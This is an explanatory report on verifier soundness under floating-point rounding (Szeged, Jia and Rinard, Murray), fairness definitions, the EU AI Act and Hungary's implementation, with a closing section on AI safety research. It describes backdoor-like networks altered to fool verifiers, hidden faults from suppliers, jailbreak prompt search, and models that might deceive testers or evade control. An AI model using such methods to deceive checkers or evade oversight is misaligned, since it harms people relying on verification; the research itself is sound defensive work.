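In most networks, a difference of 2 in 9 quadrillion would not affect the label. To show that such differences can matter, the Szeged researchers altered a small digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. The altered networks labelled 98.11 per cent of images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. Random guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

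The researchers ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. All eight passed the easiest test, but all failed the hardest test of the order of addition and the test of precision, in which the environments used different numbers of digits. In the tests they failed, the verifiers gave guarantees that did not hold in every environment.

Szász concludes that no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that most networks use. Tests of eight verifiers cannot establish this for every verifier, so the general claim depends mainly on the argument about intervals.

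### Altered and ordinary networks

One objection is that the researchers altered these networks on purpose, and rounding might never cause a false guarantee in a network that someone trained in good faith.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false guarantees in unaltered networks. They adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify. For each attack, they adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove the network robust on it, then made tiny random changes to the image until the running network mislabeled it. They attacked several standard implementations of the same layer on CPUs and GPUs, and each needed its own search.

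These images lie at the very edge of what the verifier can prove, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the difference using a verifier whose program has a machine-checked proof of correctness but which assumes that networks compute with exact numbers. In three ordinary networks, Murray found false guarantees only for extremely small limits on the change, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, measured as the total distance between two images, a search starting from real test images found none.

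Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew enormously, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For the digit network, the verifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these guarantees. For the other two networks, it refuted 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the guarantees. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss false guarantees.

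The objection is therefore right about accidental errors, which seem to be rare at practical limits. It is weaker when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the person checking it, because a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish an ordinary network from one whose rounding errors someone has enlarged.

The Szeged networks were also small. One counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, but results from small networks leave open how often rounding matters in large ones. Each neuron in a wider network sums more numbers, so a verifier has to allow for more rounding. In Murray's tests on particle physics data, this allowance lowered the share of cases proved by 0.42 percentage points for layers of 128 neurons and by 5.93 points for layers of 1,024.

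### Fixing the arithmetic or the environment

Engineers can also remove the cause by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/256. Additions are then exact in any order, as long as the total doesn't get too large for the format. Jia and Rinard recommend networks that work with whole numbers for this reason. Cordeiro and colleagues agree that these networks ease some of the problems, and note that developers often use 8-bit numbers anyway to save time and memory. But mainstream verifiers assume continuous numbers, so these networks need a different kind of verifier.

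Developers could instead keep floating-point arithmetic and specify the environment completely, including the processor, the software and the order of every addition. Some machine-learning software lets them fix the choice of algorithm. A verifier that models the same calculation could then give a valid guarantee, but Zombori and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the guarantee would apply only to that implementation. A hospital that moved the same network to a new graphics processor would need a new proof, or evidence that the new processor calculates in the same way.

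A more ambitious approach verifies the finished program instead of a mathematical description of the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent.

One of the programs shows that rounding can break a property even without an attacker. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to their sums, never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a value of x slightly above 15.

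### A verifier that allows for rounding

The Szeged researchers did not offer a practically sound verifier of their own. This does not affect their criticism of the existing ones, but it leaves users in need of a replacement. Murray's 2026 verifier partly meets that need.

It starts from a number L, the most that the lead of the correct label can change per unit of distance between two images. If the lead is 2, L is 3 and the limit ε is 0.3, a permitted change can reduce the lead by at most 0.9, so the label stays the same. This calculation assumes exact numbers. Murray therefore subtracts two allowances for rounding, E₁ for the original image and E₂ for every changed version of it, and gives a guarantee only if

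lead − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The allowances do not depend on the order of addition. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny extra term for numbers very close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53 in double precision. For the three numbers in the Szeged example, the formula allows an error of about 3 on either side of the exact sum, 2^53 + 2, so the range includes the result 2^53, which the narrow interval did not contain.

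Assuming worst-case rounding reduced the share of test images with a guarantee from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent for the digit network, but from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent for CIFAR-10. Running the network a second time at higher numerical precision to measure some of the rounding raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95 per cent. The verifier rejected every false guarantee that Murray had found and gave no guarantees for the altered networks at the usual limits.

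Murray cites the Szeged paper but did not test the verifier on that paper's networks. The verifier's rounding allowances should hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof behind them covers only one fixed order. Each guarantee applies to a stated number format, so a user who changes the format needs a new one. The verifier also handles only fairly simple networks, and Murray leaves calculations designed for particular hardware to future work. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many specialised AI chips use, the rounding allowances become so large that the verifier cannot give a guarantee for any image.

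Murray and the Szeged group disagree about whether any earlier verifier was sound for floating-point arithmetic. Murray describes ERAN, an older verifier from ETH Zürich, as sound in this sense, while Szász writes in slides that no existing verifier was. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Murray assumes standard rounding in a known format, while the Szeged researchers ask whether a guarantee still holds in whatever environment the network finally runs.

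## Fairness, EU requirements and the relation to AI safety research

### Two definitions of fairness

Even a network that resists every attack can treat groups of people unequally. Suppose a job centre uses a program to choose who gets a place on a training course. One definition of fairness, equal selection rates, requires the program to accept the same share of applicants from every group. Another, equal error rates, requires that in every group it reject the same share of the people who would finish the course and accept the same share of those who would drop out.

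A hypothetical course has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would finish, and in group B, 30 would. From each group, the program accepts 80 per cent of those who would finish and 10 per cent of those who would drop out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would finish | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Accepted, would drop out | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Accepted in total | 52 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

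The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are 52 per cent in group A and 31 per cent in group B. The job centre could equalise the selection rates by accepting 52 people from group B as well. Even if these included all 30 who would finish, the other 22 would drop out. The job centre would then have accepted 31 per cent of the people in group B who would drop out, compared with 10 per cent in group A.

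The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the share of a group that would finish, t the share of finishers that the program accepts, and f the share of dropouts that it accepts. The group's selection rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f. If t and f are the same in both groups, the two selection rates differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (t − f).

This is zero only if the groups finish at the same rate, or if t equals f, which makes the program useless because it accepts future dropouts at the same rate as future finishers. Even a perfect program would accept 60 people from one group and 30 from the other.

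Mathematics cannot settle which definition to use. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people can agree on it in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. Equal selection rates are more attractive if group B finishes less often because of earlier discrimination. Requiring equal error rates encourages accurate predictions, but the job centre can only estimate those rates because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have finished.

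### MILAB's work on fairness

MILAB's project pages list no technical result on fairness, such as a new measure, a method for reducing bias or an audit of a working system. The nearest technical project was at TK MILAB, the Centre for Social Sciences' part of the laboratory. TK MILAB's *Causal machine learning* describes the project's results. The researchers compared traditional regression with newer methods for estimating the effect of a decision. They released a program that generates artificial data with known properties, so that analysts can test a method before using it on real data. The project also produced teaching material and advice on a module for retail software.

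Causal methods could help with fairness, because whether a difference between groups is unfair can depend on its cause. Binkyte's *A Causal Perspective on Balancing Competing Goals in Trustworthy Machine Learning* presents causal reasoning as a way to handle conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness and accuracy. That work took place outside MILAB, and the Centre's project did not list fairness among its aims.

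MILAB's lawyers wrote about discrimination. "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2022), by Kitti Mezei and Nóra Bán-Forgács, starts from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and appeared in the Institute for Legal Studies' *MTA Law Working Papers*. The Centre for Social Sciences also invited Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, to give a seminar. The Centre's *An overview of Ljupcho Grozdanovski's seminar at TK MILAB* (2021) cites his article on how to prove algorithmic discrimination in EU law.

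Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. Unequal selection rates could support such a claim, though the job centre might answer that its error rates are equal. In practice, a rejected applicant would struggle to prove discrimination because only the job centre holds the necessary figures.

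### The legal project and its book

The work on discrimination was part of a wider legal project with 21 participants. TK MILAB's *Legal challenges posed by artificial intelligence* describes the project's purpose as recommending improvements to the law, with a focus on EU rules. By 2022 the participants had written about criminal law, cybercrime, self-driving vehicles and the use of AI in courts in countries including Estonia and Malaysia.

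The project's main international publication is *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence for Law in Europe*, a 15-chapter book edited by Varju and Mezei (2025). According to TK MILAB's *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence for Law in Europe has been published* (2025), the book grew out of work within the laboratory. It shares its title with a conference that the Institute for Legal Studies held in Budapest in June 2022. The opening chapter, *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in the European Legal Space* (2025), examines whether European lawmakers have found an adequate balance between promoting the technology and protecting people from it.

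*The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation* (Grozdanovski, 2025) compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A July 2023 draft bases the argument on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Both laws start from human dignity and share principles such as transparency and accuracy. The GDPR turns these principles into rights that a person can claim. For example, accuracy becomes a right to have wrong data corrected. The proposed AI Act turned them mostly into technical requirements for companies, like those in EU product safety law.

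Grozdanovski then asks whether this method suits fundamental rights. EU chemicals law tells regulators to consider evidence such as a substance's hazards, its tonnage and people's exposure to it. No comparable evidence could show a 40 per cent chance that a program will take someone's ethnic background into account. The Commission therefore presumed the thresholds for the Act's risk levels rather than measuring them. Grozdanovski still concludes that the Act protects rights, because its technical requirements oblige companies to build values into their designs, but calls this "yes" "relatively thin".

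Márton Varju's chapter gives a legal reason for this approach. As Grozdanovski summarises, the EU based the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national rules for the internal market. A law on that basis has to follow the logic of product safety more than that of human rights. Article 16, on data protection, is a second basis, but only for a few rules on police use of biometric and similar systems.

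Several objections apply to Grozdanovski's argument:

- The final Act is less one-sided than the proposal. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and a right to complain to an authority, and it requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.
- Part of the risk can be measured. Anyone with the job centre's records can count its selection rates. The difficulty lies in deciding which differences are wrong and how much they matter.
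- Even a thin "yes" may be too generous. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, considers a mainly risk-based approach a weakness. Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarian Researchers Critique EU's AI Legislation and Warn About Societal Impacts* reports that Árpád Rab, Zoltán Majó-Petri and András Koltay find product rules inadequate for protecting human rights.

Other critics want fewer obligations. The Martens Centre (2025) proposes repealing those for high-risk systems and relying instead on transparency and a broader list of banned practices. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that regulators should first use the Act to learn which measures work, because methods for assessing AI risks are immature. This argument fits the evidence on robustness, where a defence can look strong for years until someone tests it properly.

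Parts of the book were already out of date when it came out in May 2025. One chapter deals with a proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI, which the Commission had effectively dropped by February, as CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) reports.

### The EU's requirements and MILAB's research

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They were voluntary. The AI Act made parts of them binding for high-risk systems, which are mainly safety-critical parts of regulated products and systems used in eight listed areas, such as employment, education, policing and the courts. Five articles matter most here:

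- **Article 10 (data):** developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The 2021 proposal called for data "free of errors and complete", which the final text requires only "to the best extent possible".
- **Article 13 (transparency):** organisations that use a system must be able to interpret its output, and they must receive instructions that describe its accuracy and limits.
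- **Article 14 (human oversight):** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it.
- **Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity):** a system must reach an appropriate level of all three. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.
- **Article 86 (explanation):** a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers most systems in the listed areas.

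The table matches the seven requirements with these duties and with MILAB's work.

| Requirement of 2019 | Closest duty in the AI Act | Work at MILAB |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Legal studies, for example on AI in courts |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 | Attacks on networks and on verifiers, tighter bounds |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Anonymisation, legal studies of data protection |
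| Transparency | Articles 13 and 86 | Comparisons of what networks learn, but no tool for explaining single decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 | Legal studies, but no technical result |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None specific to high-risk systems | Social research on work and on attitudes to AI |
| Accountability | Article 12, on keeping records | Legal studies, including two chapters on liability |

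Robustness is the only requirement on which MILAB has many technical results. Its research fits Article 86 least well. Someone the job centre rejects wants to know what counted against the application, and comparing two networks' inner layers cannot show this.

### What the Szeged results imply for Article 15

Article 15 neither specifies how strong an attack a system must withstand nor requires a mathematical proof. The consequences for a company that has to show compliance are therefore inferred from the Szeged results.

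A robustness score means little unless the company also states which attacks it used, how many steps they took and how large a change they allowed. In the segmentation study, an assessor who saw only the result of the weakest attack would have approved a model with almost no robustness. For a car's camera, the assessor should also ask for separate results on small and distant objects.

A company that relies on a verifier should record the number format, software and processor for which the guarantee holds. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but an engineer may not think of a new graphics processor as one. The company could avoid some of this work by using a verifier that accounts for rounding, such as Murray's, but for now this would work only for simple networks.

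A network bought from an outside supplier warrants more suspicion. Zombori and colleagues hid a fault that neither an ordinary accuracy test nor a complete verifier revealed, so passing both is weak evidence if the supplier has a reason to cheat. For networks trained in good faith, rounding seldom seems to matter at practical limits. Since Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, demanding a practically sound proof for every high-risk system would be hard to justify, and testing with strong attacks is a more reasonable minimum.

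### Dates, standards and Hungarian law

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. MILAB closed 21 months before the first of the new dates, so its researchers never worked with companies already bound by Article 15.

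Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act, and authorities will presume that a company complies if it follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed up the work, and the first standard, on quality management, reached public consultation only at the end of that month.

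Herman (2026), in *Az EU AI Act hazai implementációja*, expects the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to be important in practice. This standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company could meet it and still test its networks with weak attacks, so it cannot replace a technical standard for robustness.

Hungary implemented the Act through Act LXXV of 2025 and Government Decree 344/2025. As Herman describes, Hungary appointed two existing organisations as authorities and set up a new council:

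- The National Accreditation Authority appoints and monitors the organisations that assess high-risk systems.
- A market surveillance authority under the minister responsible for business development inspects systems and imposes fines. It also runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision.
- The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council coordinates strategy.

Before the law passed, officials and lawyers discussed the plans at an event that MILAB co-hosted. The Institute for Legal Studies' *The evolving role of legal scholarship* (2025) reports that the draft set a maximum fine of HUF 13.3 billion for banned practices. The planned council included the central bank, the competition and data protection authorities, and the Academy of Sciences.

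Zsolt Ződi, a participant in MILAB's legal project, predicted at the event that assessments of AI's effects on human rights would become a "ticking exercise" for auditors. Ződi argued that such effects are hard to quantify and fit badly into a system for checking products. Ződi also expected nearly all AI in the public sector to count as high-risk, which would make these assessments common in Hungarian offices.

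Herman reaches a similar conclusion about organisations. Hungary has built the institutions, but Herman thinks compliance remains formal and a culture of managing ethical risk is at an early stage. Herman drew on laws, standards and academic literature and did not survey organisations, so the judgement is informed but untested. It would be easier to assess once the high-risk duties apply and the authorities have inspected some systems.

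### AI safety research on advanced models

The EU's rules for high-risk systems mostly concern programs with a defined task. Much of today's AI safety research concerns advanced general models, which write text and software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers study whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend, deceive the people who test it or evade their control.

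The two fields share the problem of adversarial robustness. People who want a language model to break its rules search for a prompt that works, much as an attacker searches for a perturbation. Weak tests can mislead here too, because a model that resists known prompts may fail against a better search. The mathematical definition of robustness is harder to apply to prompts. A change within the limit of 8/255 is hardly noticeable in a photograph, but a prompt can be any text, and changing one word can reverse its meaning.

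Safety researchers disagree about whether proofs can make advanced AI safe. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argued for pursuing such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets that definition within the model. Andrew Dickson replied to such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need far more complete models and measurements than anyone has.

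The Szeged work on soundness supports part of Dickson's objection. Even for a small network that reads digits, a proof about the mathematical function could fail for the program that ran on the computer, because the proof left out the order of additions. A model of a hospital or a power grid leaves out much more. But Murray could close the gap for simple networks by including rounding in the proof, so such a mismatch is sometimes a reason to improve the model rather than give up on guarantees.

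Advanced models are also far larger than the networks current verifiers can handle, and they commonly run in the low-precision arithmetic on which Murray's verifier failed. Supporters of guarantees can answer that a verifier could check each result, such as software the model has written, instead of the whole network. Automated proof has improved greatly since 2024, which makes this more realistic, but someone still has to write down what the software must never do.

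The Szeged researchers' documented influence is on verification research such as Murray's, which concerns the robustness of classifiers rather than the goals of advanced models.

MILAB itself did not work on those goals, or on whether language models deceive people. Its language researchers tried to reduce false statements by models, which is related to honesty, but a model can be wrong without any tendency to mislead. TK MILAB, at the Centre for Social Sciences, lists 14 projects, several of which used language models as tools, for instance to analyse political texts and central bank statements. One of the Centre's lawyers, Boldizsár Szentgáli-Tóth, asked whether AI systems should have legal personality and the right to vote, which concerns their status rather than their behaviour.

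MILAB's links with European research networks are not well documented. *Magyar Machine Learning Találkozó* (2025), MILAB SZTAKI's announcement of a machine-learning meeting in Budapest, lists building connections with ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, as part of the laboratory's main mission. This does not show that MILAB is a member of ELLIS. The announcement does not mention ELSA, TAILOR or ENFIELD, three EU-funded networks whose subjects are closer to trustworthy AI. The three-day meeting in August 2025 brought Hungarian researchers from foreign institutions together with colleagues and doctoral students in Hungary.
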